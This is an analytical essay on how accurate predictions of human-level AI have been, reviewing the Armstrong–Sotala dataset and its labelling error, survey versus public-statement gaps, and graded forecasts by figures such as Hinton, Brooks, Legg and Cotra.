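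Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed those 95 predictions. Few gave a single clear year, so Armstrong reduced each one to a "median" date. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint. If someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year, and for a group of experts he took the middle expert's answer. Some people had predicted superintelligence, or something slightly short of human level, and he used their dates unchanged. Phrases such as "within thirty years" required judgment, because they could mean a range with its midpoint 15 years away or a deadline 30 years away. The data include Armstrong's own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he counted as a non-expert's and no longer believed.

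Armstrong and Sotala then compared 62 predictions labelled "expert" with 33 labelled "non-expert". The experts often disagreed with each other by fifty years or more. About a third of the expert predictions (21 of 62) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing to predictions of AI timelines, and that people of all kinds favour a date about twenty years away. One popular explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the predictor's work seem relevant but too distant to embarrass them during their career.

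They had expected experts to do badly, because nobody had ever received feedback on when human-level AI arrives. They also complained that many predictors simply extended the growth of computing power until it matched the brain, without showing that AI needed no new ideas. That complaint looks weaker now than in 2012, because so much progress since then has come from using more computing power.

They found little support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

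Even with correct labels, 95 predictions would have been too few to show that experts and non-experts predict similar timelines. The shares of expert and non-expert predictions that put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away were 34% and 39%, and the margin of error on the difference is about ±20 percentage points.

### Grace's correction

The labels were wrong. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, had been working with the same data. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), she pointed out that the public spreadsheet had no column saying who was an expert. It did have eight columns recording how each person had arrived at a prediction, for example through a causal model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority". The "expert authority" label applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, which matches the numbers of supposed experts and non-experts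 in the paper. Sotala thought that this label must have been mistaken for a record of who was an expert, and he and Armstrong agreed that the finding rested on an error.

"Expert authority" seems to have covered predictions by experts who gave no reason beyond their own intuition, as well as predictions by non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. An AI researcher who backed up a date with a model therefore counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who quoted AI researchers counted as an expert. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter were classed as non-experts, and the magazine writer Brad Darrach was classed as an expert. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, were in both groups because the dataset had several predictions from each.

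The comparison is therefore very weak evidence about experts, but this doesn't mean that experts predict better than amateurs. Grace found only about ten entries obviously in the wrong group, so the labels partly tracked expertise, and a proper comparison might still find no difference. Grace had no time to run one. By then the claim had circulated for four years, and Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) had repeated it in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*.

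Armstrong redid the chart using four groups from AI Impacts' edited version of the data. "AGI researchers" are people who work specifically on general AI.

| Group | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, with AGI researchers and futurists the most likely to predict dates about twenty years away. But the percentages are consistent with groups of just 13 AGI researchers, 22 other AI researchers, 15 futurists and 8 others. With groups this small, a gap as large as the one between AGI researchers and other AI researchers in the middle column would occur by chance about one time in six.

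### The cleaned version

According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the project removed duplicates, survey results that the original had counted as single predictions, entries that weren't about general AI, and repeat predictions that the same person made within ten years of each other. It also dropped some entries whose collection looked biased and added a few that Wang and Potter had missed. This left 65 predictions.

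AI Impacts also replaced Armstrong's single date with two: the earliest year by which a statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not, and the latest year by which it implies that human-level AI is still less likely than not. The statement "AI will arrive in about 2045" gets 2045 for both dates. The statement "there will be no AI by 2080" gets 2080 for the second date and nothing for the first.

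The median "more likely" date was 2037, the median "less likely" date was 2033, and the median of Armstrong's dates was 2030. How one interprets people's statements can therefore shift the median by seven years. The "more likely" date also tends to be later than the date people believe. If someone expects AI by 2020 and an interviewer asks whether it will exist by 2060, their "yes" is recorded as 2060.

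These are the medians for predictions made since 2000, using the "more likely" date:

| Group | People | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

AGI researchers expected human-level AI 18 years sooner than other AI researchers did, probably partly because people who think AGI is close are more likely to choose to work on it. AI Impacts didn't check whether the two groups made their predictions at different times, which could also explain some of the gap. Whatever the cause, the AGI researchers' median will have been the closer of the two if human-level AI arrives before 2042.

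These 65 predictions are not a reliable guide to the opinion of the field. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, found that 46 of the 65 came from three sources: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit set of futurists who got to know each other in the 1990s, largely on a few mailing lists, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist, held in 2011 and 2012. Most of those interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI had created. MIRI's contractors seem to have found the predictions that were easiest for people in MIRI's circle to find, and Muehlhauser suspects that searchers from the machine learning community would have found a different set.

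### Public statements against survey answers

AI Impacts expected people who volunteer predictions to differ from people who answer surveys, because those with exciting views or strong agendas have more reason to speak up. The project therefore took seven sets of survey answers and looked up the median date in public statements by similar people. The sample sizes below come from AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys*.

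| Survey | People | Median in similar public statements | Median in survey | Survey compared with statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel's interviews, AI researchers | not given | 2051 | 2062 | 11 years later |
| Kruel's interviews, AGI researchers | not given | 2033 | 2031 | 2 years earlier |
| AGI-09, an AGI conference | 21 | 2033 | 2040 | 7 years later |
| Winter Intelligence, a conference on AGI's impacts | 35 | 2033–2062 | 2050 | within the range |
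| Klein, readers of a blog | 888 | 2030–2062 | 2050 | within the range |
| AI@50, a conference | not given | 2051–2062 | 2056 | within the range |
| Bainbridge, technology experts | 26 | 2062 | 2085 | 23 years later |

Four of the seven comparisons give a definite number, and the average gap across those four is just under ten years. Most of that gap comes from the Bainbridge survey. That comparison uses 2062 as the median for "others", a group of six people, but the same page elsewhere gives 2101. AI Impacts kept editing the dataset, so the two figures may come from different versions. If 2101 is correct, the Bainbridge survey's median is 16 years earlier than that of the public statements, and the average gap across the four comparisons is zero.

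AI Impacts counted Kruel's interviews both as statements and as a survey, so they are also on both sides of the comparison, and those two rows partly compare people with themselves. Without Kruel and Bainbridge, the only definite number left is a gap of seven years, from 21 people at one conference.

The true gap could also be larger. Over a third of the "public statements" are dates that people gave in interviews because Kruel asked for them. Counting these as statements probably makes the two groups look more alike than they are. Using the "more likely" date makes statements look later than the beliefs behind them, which also shrinks the gap. Half of the people at AI@50 said that AI was more than fifty years away, so that survey's median was some unknown year after 2056 and may lie outside the range.

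AI Impacts describes the comparison as rough, with surveys giving dates zero to two decades later than public statements. It concludes that people with surprising views tend to speak up, which probably makes the median public statement less than a decade too early. That seems like a reasonable reading of the table, although the table is also consistent with no gap.

The gap could arise because people who expect AI soon may be more likely to speak in public, or because the same person may name an earlier date to an audience than on a form. Separating these explanations would require comparing people's public statements with their own private answers. The distinction makes little difference to a minister who hears only the public statements, since those would be skewed toward early dates in both cases.

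Public predictions can lean early and still be right. In the row for AI researchers in Kruel's interviews, the public date is 2051 and the survey date is 2062, so the public date will be closer if human-level AI arrives before the middle of 2056. After the progress of the past few years, many people would consider that likely.

The comparison is also about whether people spoke publicly, which is only loosely related to how famous they are, so a little-known futurist with a website counts as much as a Turing Award winner.

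A similar gap exists today between the best-known figures and the field as a whole. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest large survey of AI researchers had a median of 2047, while some credible forecasters, including heads of leading AI companies, expected AGI within one to four years. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, company leaders have been among the most accurate about recent progress despite their commercial interest, though they were still too optimistic.

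### Simon, Minsky and Michie's survey

People who argue that famous AI researchers can't forecast often quote the field's founders. Herbert Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in about 1978. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

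In a poll from around 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when human-level AI would arrive. Donald Michie published the results, but AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it isn't clear whether he ran the poll, and his paper gives few details of the method. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a blog post that Armstrong published on Sotala's behalf, gives the counts. Nobody expected adult human-level AI in five years, and one person expected it in ten. Sixteen said twenty years, 20 said fifty, and 26 said more than fifty.

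Of the 63 people who answered Michie's 1972 survey, 46 thought human-level AI would take about fifty years or longer. The median estimate was fifty years, which pointed to 2022. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) points out that this was longer than the thirty to forty years typical of later surveys. If Greg Brockman is right that AGI arrived with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the median estimate was about four years too early, while Simon's and Good's predictions were more than forty years too early.

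This is probably the most striking case in AI of ordinary researchers forecasting better than famous ones, but the comparison is rather unfair. Most of the famous predictions were made five to fifteen years before the survey, and the field had suffered some bad disappointments in between. By 1970 Good had also changed his mind and was predicting an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years, which would have put him close to the 16 respondents who said twenty years. The survey's options were also crude, since someone who expected AI in 35 years had to choose between 20 and 50.

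Some of the famous quotes are also less straightforward than they seem. Muehlhauser checked the originals and found that Simon's line about "any work" comes from a passage in which Simon expects people to keep their advantage in several kinds of job, including some face-to-face services, so it isn't clear that he had human-level AI in mind. In the most extreme quote of the period, from a 1970 *Life* magazine article, Minsky promises a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied ever saying it. Brad Darrach, the journalist later counted as an expert because of the misread column, wrote the article. He also got the name of the robot he was describing wrong and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

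Some famous people were much more careful. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, said in 1977 that human-level AI would take "five to 500 years" and would need conceptual breakthroughs first. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, warned in 1961 that tasks such as language translation might need a new type of computer that could be very hard to invent. Hardly anyone quotes these remarks as examples of early AI forecasting. Muehlhauser adds that the vast majority of early AI papers said nothing about how fast the field would move, possibly because the sceptics saw less reason to write about it. The predictions that survive from the period are mostly the boldest ones, made by its most confident people.

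Armstrong and Sotala made this worse by recording a poll of dozens of scientists as a single entry with the median expert's predicted date. Grace counted only eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the dataset, so Michie's 63 respondents should have outweighed all of them together.

*Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* used the poll to suggest that mainstream experts are more cautious than those who volunteer their views. AI Impacts objected that the poll was from the 1970s, while the statements it was compared with came mostly from recent decades. Using only early statements would have widened the gap, since those tended to be more optimistic, but there are only a handful of them.

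In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to the field, argued that the AI methods of the day would soon run into trouble. Muehlhauser thinks he was largely right, and for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong and colleagues compared him with the scientists who organised the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched the field. They write that the Dartmouth group should have been the more reliable forecasters by every reasonable standard, but Dreyfus turned out to be right. This doesn't show that outsiders forecast better, because nobody has counted the outside critics whose arguments failed. One such critic was the librarian Mortimer Taube, whose 1961 book Muehlhauser stopped reading after four chapters he found unpersuasive.

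### What has come due

Armstrong and Sotala counted 15 failed predictions in 2012. The group medians that AI Impacts published put rough limits on the number today. Of the 18 predictions in the cleaned dataset made before 2000, between nine and twelve named a year that has already passed, as did at most 20 of the 41 made since then. The overall median is 2037, so most of the predictions can't be judged yet.

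All the predictions from Michie's respondents can now be checked. The 37 who said fifty years or less predicted human-level AI by 2022, and few people would say it existed by then. The other 26 said only that it would take more than fifty years, and they were right.

Ranking people by these results would be meaningless because, until human-level AI arrives, a predicted date can only turn out to be too early. Suppose one researcher said "twenty years" in 1995 and another said the same in 2010. The first prediction has failed and the second is still open, but the second researcher has shown no more skill. A ranking made today would mostly favor people who were cautious or who made their predictions recently.

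Once human-level AI arrives, it will be possible to calculate how many years off each person was. But all 65 predictions are about the same event, so each person will in effect have answered only one question. People will also disagree about the date of arrival, as they already do over Astra.

Brier scores wouldn't help much in comparing these forecasters, because hardly anyone in the dataset gave a probability. The median dates that AI Impacts worked out are, by definition, the years by which each forecaster gives human-level AI about a 50% chance of existing, so everyone would get about the same score.

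The dataset also doesn't record how well known the forecasters were. A researcher could add that from old newspapers and citation counts, but perhaps only thirty of the predictions have expired, and nearly all of those were wrong in the same direction. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting in general.

### Newer collections

By 2018 AI Impacts knew of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI, including survey answers, according to *Forecasting AI Progress Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*. Finding predictions is easier than compiling them without biasing the result. *Timeline of AI timelines*, a wiki page covering 1950 to 2023, includes the famous predictions by Turing, Simon and Good, but it has nothing between 1965 and 1988 and omits Michie's survey, so someone who relied on it would conclude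 that early researchers were all optimists.

The most useful of the newer collections is probably a yearly list on LessWrong. In the latest edition, *2025 in ai predictions*, jessicata graded eleven predictions about 2025. One was right, one was partly right, and nine were wrong or mostly wrong. Eight of those nine overestimated AI progress. jessicata calls the list a convenience sample and warns that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect AI to be impressive.

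Short-term predictions have the advantage of coming due soon, and they cover many different events. The list also includes both chief executives and anonymous social media accounts, a range that a study of prominence needs. But eleven predictions are far too few for such a study, and only one came with a probability, a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, during 2025. None did, so the prediction's Brier score was 0.36. The list will become more useful as the dozens of predictions it records for 2026 to 2035 come due.

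Other collections contain only failed predictions. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 missed predictions by 30 people, with deadlines that had passed by late August 2026. Only two were too pessimistic. Elon Musk has the most, with six, but we can't judge his accuracy from that without knowing how many predictions he made in total. The list also includes a prediction only if the person who made it was "notable" and somebody later published an assessment of it. An obscure researcher who was wrong six times wouldn't appear, so the list would make famous people look bad even if they forecast as well as everyone else.

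These lists can also be historically unreliable. Boys Who Cried AI, a similar website, includes the "three to eight years" quote among Minsky's failed predictions, more than fifty years after he denied saying it.

The AI Prophecy Index is organised by person and is meant to record what each forecaster predicted and what then happened, whether or not the result is flattering. It tracks 22 predictions each by the researchers Carl Shulman and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and 12 by Ajeya Cotra. The sample is small, and all three are known for thinking that AI could transform the world soon.

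## The scored records of well-known AI figures

Most of the best-known people in AI have made a few memorable predictions, usually without a probability. These cases can't show whether famous people forecast worse than obscure ones, because nobody wrote down the obscure ones' predictions at the time, but they do show what kinds of mistakes famous people make. Heads of AI companies have tended to predict the right developments but too early, while prominent sceptics have predicted AI's progress well in robotics and badly in mathematics. The fullest records belong to people who committed to a whole set of forecasts in advance, most of whom are much less famous.

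A forecast can miss its deadline because the event happened late or because it never happened. jessicata's list includes a 60% forecast that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem during 2025, which did not happen. But AI solved one of these problems in September 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In November, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). A minister who had believed the forecast would have been about nine months early, which is very different from preparing for something that never happens.

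| Forecast | Made | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton: AI will read scans better than radiologists | 2016 | 2021, or 2026 at the latest | Missed 2021; unclear for 2026. Radiologists are in short supply |
| Musk: AI smarter than any single human | 2024 | End of 2025 | Hasn't happened |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Late at leading AI companies; unclear elsewhere |
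| Altman: AI agents may join the workforce | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Roughly on time in programming, late elsewhere |
| Marcus: world-class AI mathematicians are "pure fantasy" | 2025 | 2026 | Wrong |
| Brooks: no driverless taxis in 50 big US cities before 2028 | 2018 | 2028 | Almost certainly right |
| Legg: human-level AI most likely around 2025 | 2009 | None | Depends on the definition of human-level AI |

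### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better within five years, or ten at most. The number of active radiologists in the United States has since grown by about 10%, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and employers can't find enough of them.

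The economist Gans, who was in the room, recalls that Hinton shared the stage with fellow AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton, and that nobody objected. Gans distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over reading images from his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice was clearly wrong. Diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time, and the main US public health insurers pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. Radiologists would therefore have kept their jobs for a while even if AI had become better than them at reading scans in 2021.

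The prediction about images is harder to grade. Most radiology models in 2025 were still built to detect a single condition in one type of image, so a hospital would have needed dozens of them to cover a day's work. Hinton therefore missed his five-year date. His ten-year date has also passed, but figures on jobs and pay don't show whether AI reads scans better than people do.

In 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. That is a reasonable defence of the prediction, but the timing mattered a great deal for his advice to stop training radiologists. Residency takes five or six years, so a country that had followed the advice in 2016 would have an even worse shortage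 today.

Hinton was an expert on how well a neural network could learn to recognise a tumour, but not on insurance, regulation or radiologists' daily work. Gans and his co-authors looked into those questions for their book *Prediction Machines* and concluded that at least five tasks, such as choosing which image to take, would still need a human for some time.

### Short deadlines from company heads

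In April 2024 Elon Musk said AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". In 2025 he said superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and would arrive in 2026 "for sure". With less than four weeks of 2026 left, AI has done things in mathematics that no human had managed, but it can't beat every human at everything. Human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, according to VentureBeat. In August the researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that AI was clearly far from being able to organise an ordinary wedding for 100 guests.

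Musk's predicted date for AI smarter than people moved by only about a year between 2020 and late 2024, and it may turn out to be just a few years too early. In 2020 he said AI would be "vastly smarter" than people within five years, according to Keenable. He was still saying 2025 in late 2023 and early 2024, but had moved to 2026 by November 2024, according to inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard*. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that he has also said AI will "100%" exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. This is one of the few forecasts by a company head that comes with a probability. Because he gave 100%, its Brier score will be either 0 or 1.

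Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and essentially all of it in twelve. Graders agree that he missed the first deadline. Keenable reports later public estimates of around 25 to 30% for major companies, though such figures vary with the company and the method. Readers of jessicata's list disagreed about what Amodei had meant. One took him to mean lines of code. Another pointed out that he was talking about jobs and so probably meant economically useful code. jessicata thought counting lines was meaningless, since a short script can generate any number of them, and preferred to count the code that big companies put into their products.

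The change came soon after Amodei's deadline. *November Inflection* (2026), an essay on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, puts the turning point in November 2025, when new models from Anthropic and OpenAI made many harder programming problems solvable. Its author stopped writing code by hand around then, after almost four decades. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Amodei's forecast was therefore wrong, but it was much closer than a score of "missed" suggests, especially for anyone choosing a career in 2025.

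Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as missed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) describes a more mixed year. Agents that book travel or order food struggled to find users, but Anthropic's coding agent was already earning more than $500 million a year by September. Whether Altman's forecast came true depends on what counts as joining the workforce, and strictly speaking, a forecast that something "might" happen can't be wrong.

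Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders expected in six months took between six and 18 months. A year's delay is small in absolute terms, but it means the slowest developments took three times as long as the leaders had forecast.

### Marcus, LeCun and the mathematicians

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and one of the best-known critics of current AI, did well on his most carefully worded forecast. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had agreed on a list of hard tasks, such as writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. Marcus predicted that no single system would manage more than four of them by the end of 2025. jessicata graded this as correct, though one reader thought the best model of the time could probably do the coding task.

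Marcus also predicted that humanoid household robots would be "all demo and very little product" in 2026. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a fellow sceptic, agreed in his mid-2026 review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He compared the homes in humanoid robot demonstrations to movie sets, with wide, clear walkways and no people around.

Marcus was badly wrong about mathematics. In 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said world-class AI mathematicians would probably emerge within a year. According to Todd, Marcus called a similar forecast Schmidt made in July 2025 "pure fantasy". In July 2026 several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, and by mid-August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open research questions. The two Millennium Prize problems were solved that autumn. Schmidt's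 date was about right or a few months early. Both men are famous, so fame would not have helped the minister choose between them.

Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, is a useful comparison because he gave a probability. He put the chance of AI solving a maths problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by the end of 2027 at only 7%. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.86, close to the worst possible score of 1. He also forecast that the top score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Both forecasts were much too cautious, even though critics had accused him of falling for company hype when he argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030.

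Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is probably the most eminent sceptic. AI Forecast Ledger lists his view that human-level AI is about a decade away as pending. As with the older timeline predictions, nobody can show that his date is too late until human-level AI arrives, and even then he could dispute that it has arrived.

### Kurzweil and Brooks as their own graders

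Ray Kurzweil has made far more dated predictions than most futurists, and his score depends on who grades them. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and rated 86% of them correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2012 study of AI timelines, later asked volunteers to grade Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009, and they judged about as many wrong as right. That is far below Kurzweil's 86%, though not bad for detailed predictions made ten years ahead. A second group graded his 1999 predictions for 2019 and found more than half of them clearly false.

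Brooks has been unusually conscientious about reviewing his forecasts. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he concluded that they had held up well but that overall he had been "a little too optimistic". Many readers had thought him very pessimistic in 2018. For example, he annoyed some people by predicting that electric cars wouldn't reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%.

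The format of the predictions makes this record look better than it is. Most of Brooks's predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a prediction fails only if the event comes early, so it counts as accurate even if the event happens a century after that year. Brooks now thinks his dates for people living on Mars, 2032 and 2036, were "wildly optimistic", but he still expects to mark them as not wrong.

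Brooks is also the judge in unclear cases. He predicted that no driverless taxi service would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point, even within part of a city, before 2032. Many people would say that Waymo, Google's sister company, already does this. Brooks disagrees because remote workers sometimes give the cars instructions. He has a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that seem to have arrived sooner than he predicted but that he thinks fall short of what companies promised. He did agree to count Waymo's service when judging whether such taxis would reach 50 big cities before 2028. This makes the test harder for him, but it makes little difference because Waymo expected to be in only ten cities by the end of 2026.

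Brooks also gives himself credit for predicting in 2018 that the next big thing in AI would become generally accepted between 2023 and 2027. He says that large language models fit this perfectly, though he had no idea that they would be what came next. But his prediction was about the next big thing "beyond deep learning", and large language models are deep learning, so a strict grader would probably not give him the point. He had also expected the popular press to be declaring by 2020 that the deep-learning era was over, which Keenable counts as a miss.

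His record is best on machines that have to work in the physical world. He has decades of experience with them, and one of his companies has sold millions of cleaning robots. He also seems to know his limits. He nearly predicted when Bitcoin would fall to $200, but held back because he decided he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrencies. Bitcoin's price later rose far above its 2018 level.

### Legg's early forecast

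Shane Legg gave a full probability distribution for human-level AI before he was well known. In December 2009 he was a researcher at University College London, and he co-founded DeepMind the following year. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), he wrote that for the past ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He put the most likely year at about 2025 and the average at 2028, with a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

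The researcher Carl Shulman commented under the post that the 90% range looked too narrow, because other people with similar knowledge disagreed. He mentioned Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in AI and neuroscience, who disagreed strongly. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed all the relevant research had roughly similar estimates, though he admitted this was probably a biased sample. Legg's forecast has held up far better than most people would have expected in 2009.

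In the same post, Legg predicted that the fastest supercomputer would reach about 10<sup>18</sup> calculations a second by 2020. A supercomputer first officially reached that speed in 2022, so his ten-year forecast was about two years early.

Legg has hardly changed his date since. In 2025 he said that his forecast now implied a 50% chance of AGI within three years. In November 2026 he put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. Minimal AGI may be easier to reach than the human-level AI he had in mind in 2009, so the 2009 and 2026 forecasts may not be about the same event.

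In 2009 Legg also predicted that when human-level AI arrived, sceptics would deny it. The dispute over GPT-6 Astra fits this prediction well, but it would fit just as well if the sceptics were right. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Greg Brockman nor Jensen Huang named a test or definition when they said AGI had arrived. Even on a named test, ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that let it keep its earlier reasoning between steps. Someone who had forecast a score above 90% would need to have specified which software counted.

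### Three sets of forecasts fixed in advance

Each edition of the *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following year's edition grades all of them. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses (State of AI Report, 2026). The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if each partly right prediction counts as half a hit.

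The forecasters did better at predicting what AI companies would do than what investors and governments would do. Counting partial hits as half, they scored 75% on industry and 38% each on investment and geopolitics. The last two categories had only four predictions each. Many of the missed predictions were premature. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls.

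It is hard to say whether 48% is good, because nobody else answered the same questions and the predictions have no probabilities. The forecasters argue that they choose unlikely events on purpose, since predicting that nothing unusual happens would "score well and say nothing", which seems fair. If we count partial hits as misses and assume they were 60% sure of each prediction, their Brier score would be about 0.26. If they were 90% sure, it would be about 0.43, much worse than the 0.25 they would get by saying 50% every time.

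In April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, top-ranked forecaster Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, which they later revised to about 75%. A development that the scenario put two years away would take about three years and one month at 65% of the scenario's pace, or two years and eight months at 75%.

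These averages hide large differences. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The actual best score reached only 74.5%. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. By September 2026, the leading AI company was earning about $65 billion a year, according to Todd, compared with $38 billion in the scenario.

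The result also depends on how the predictions are combined. The 65% figure is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking the median would have given 84%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an August regrade, put the pace at roughly 70 to 90%. But it left out some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the worst misses. The team may have had good reasons for this, but it makes the two figures hard to compare.

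Some of the scenario's qualitative predictions for 2026 also failed. As far as the team can tell, the Chinese government has not merged the country's AI projects, and a survey measure of how much the public cares about AI hasn't risen as predicted. The team calls the survey prediction its biggest error, but wonders whether it picked the wrong survey.

The scenario's grade is an imperfect measure of its authors' accuracy, because the scenario described roughly the most likely path and most of the other possibilities they had in mind were slower. Lifland's median for an AI that could outperform the best human programmers was 2030, while the team's model gave December 2028. So progress has been slower than in the scenario, but perhaps not slower than its authors expected.

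Ajeya Cotra's forecasts are the most suitable for scoring, because she registers them in advance and attaches probabilities. In December 2024 she answered a public survey about 2025. She explained on Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark and badly underestimated the leading AI companies' revenue, predicting about $17 billion when the survey's organisers recorded $30.5 billion. Other respondents made the same two mistakes on average, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo. Her errors are therefore better evidence of how surprising the year was than of her skill.

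In January 2026 Cotra named five tasks she gave AI about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones she gave about a 20% chance. By mid-August AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, playing *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest IMO problem. It had probably done a third, making a simple story game. It was close to making a coherent four-minute video, and nobody could tell whether it could organise a child's birthday party. Of the five harder tasks, it had arguably done only one, writing a paper good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. Cotra thought AI had achieved this "in spirit", although critics said it still explained its proofs too badly to publish them.

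These ten forecasts show how much a score can depend on the grader, even when the forecaster has done almost everything right. If the video and the party don't happen and the paper counts, Cotra's Brier score is 0.22, not much better than saying 50% every time. If the video and the party do happen by the end of December and the paper doesn't count, the score is 0.04, which is excellent.

Cotra estimates that AI reached these milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. She overestimated benchmark progress in 2025 and underestimated it in 2026, so one year's results would have been a poor guide to whether she tends to predict too much progress or too little. She also gave a 10% chance to AI almost fully automating AI research by the end of 2026, and a 0.5% chance to humans permanently losing control of AI. If neither happens, the two forecasts will score well, at 0.01 and 0.000025,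 but a critic could still present them as failed predictions of doom.

### Why prediction ledgers can't settle the question

In 2011 Shane Legg put the chance of human-level AI by 2018 at 10%. Boys Who Cried AI's *Shane Legg* lists 2018 as his predicted date and marks him "incorrect" because it didn't happen by then. Yet a 10% forecast for something that doesn't happen has a Brier score of 0.01, close to the perfect score of 0. Keenable also counts the forecast as a miss, but it warns readers that Legg had given a range of probabilities and that the list grades only the early end of it.

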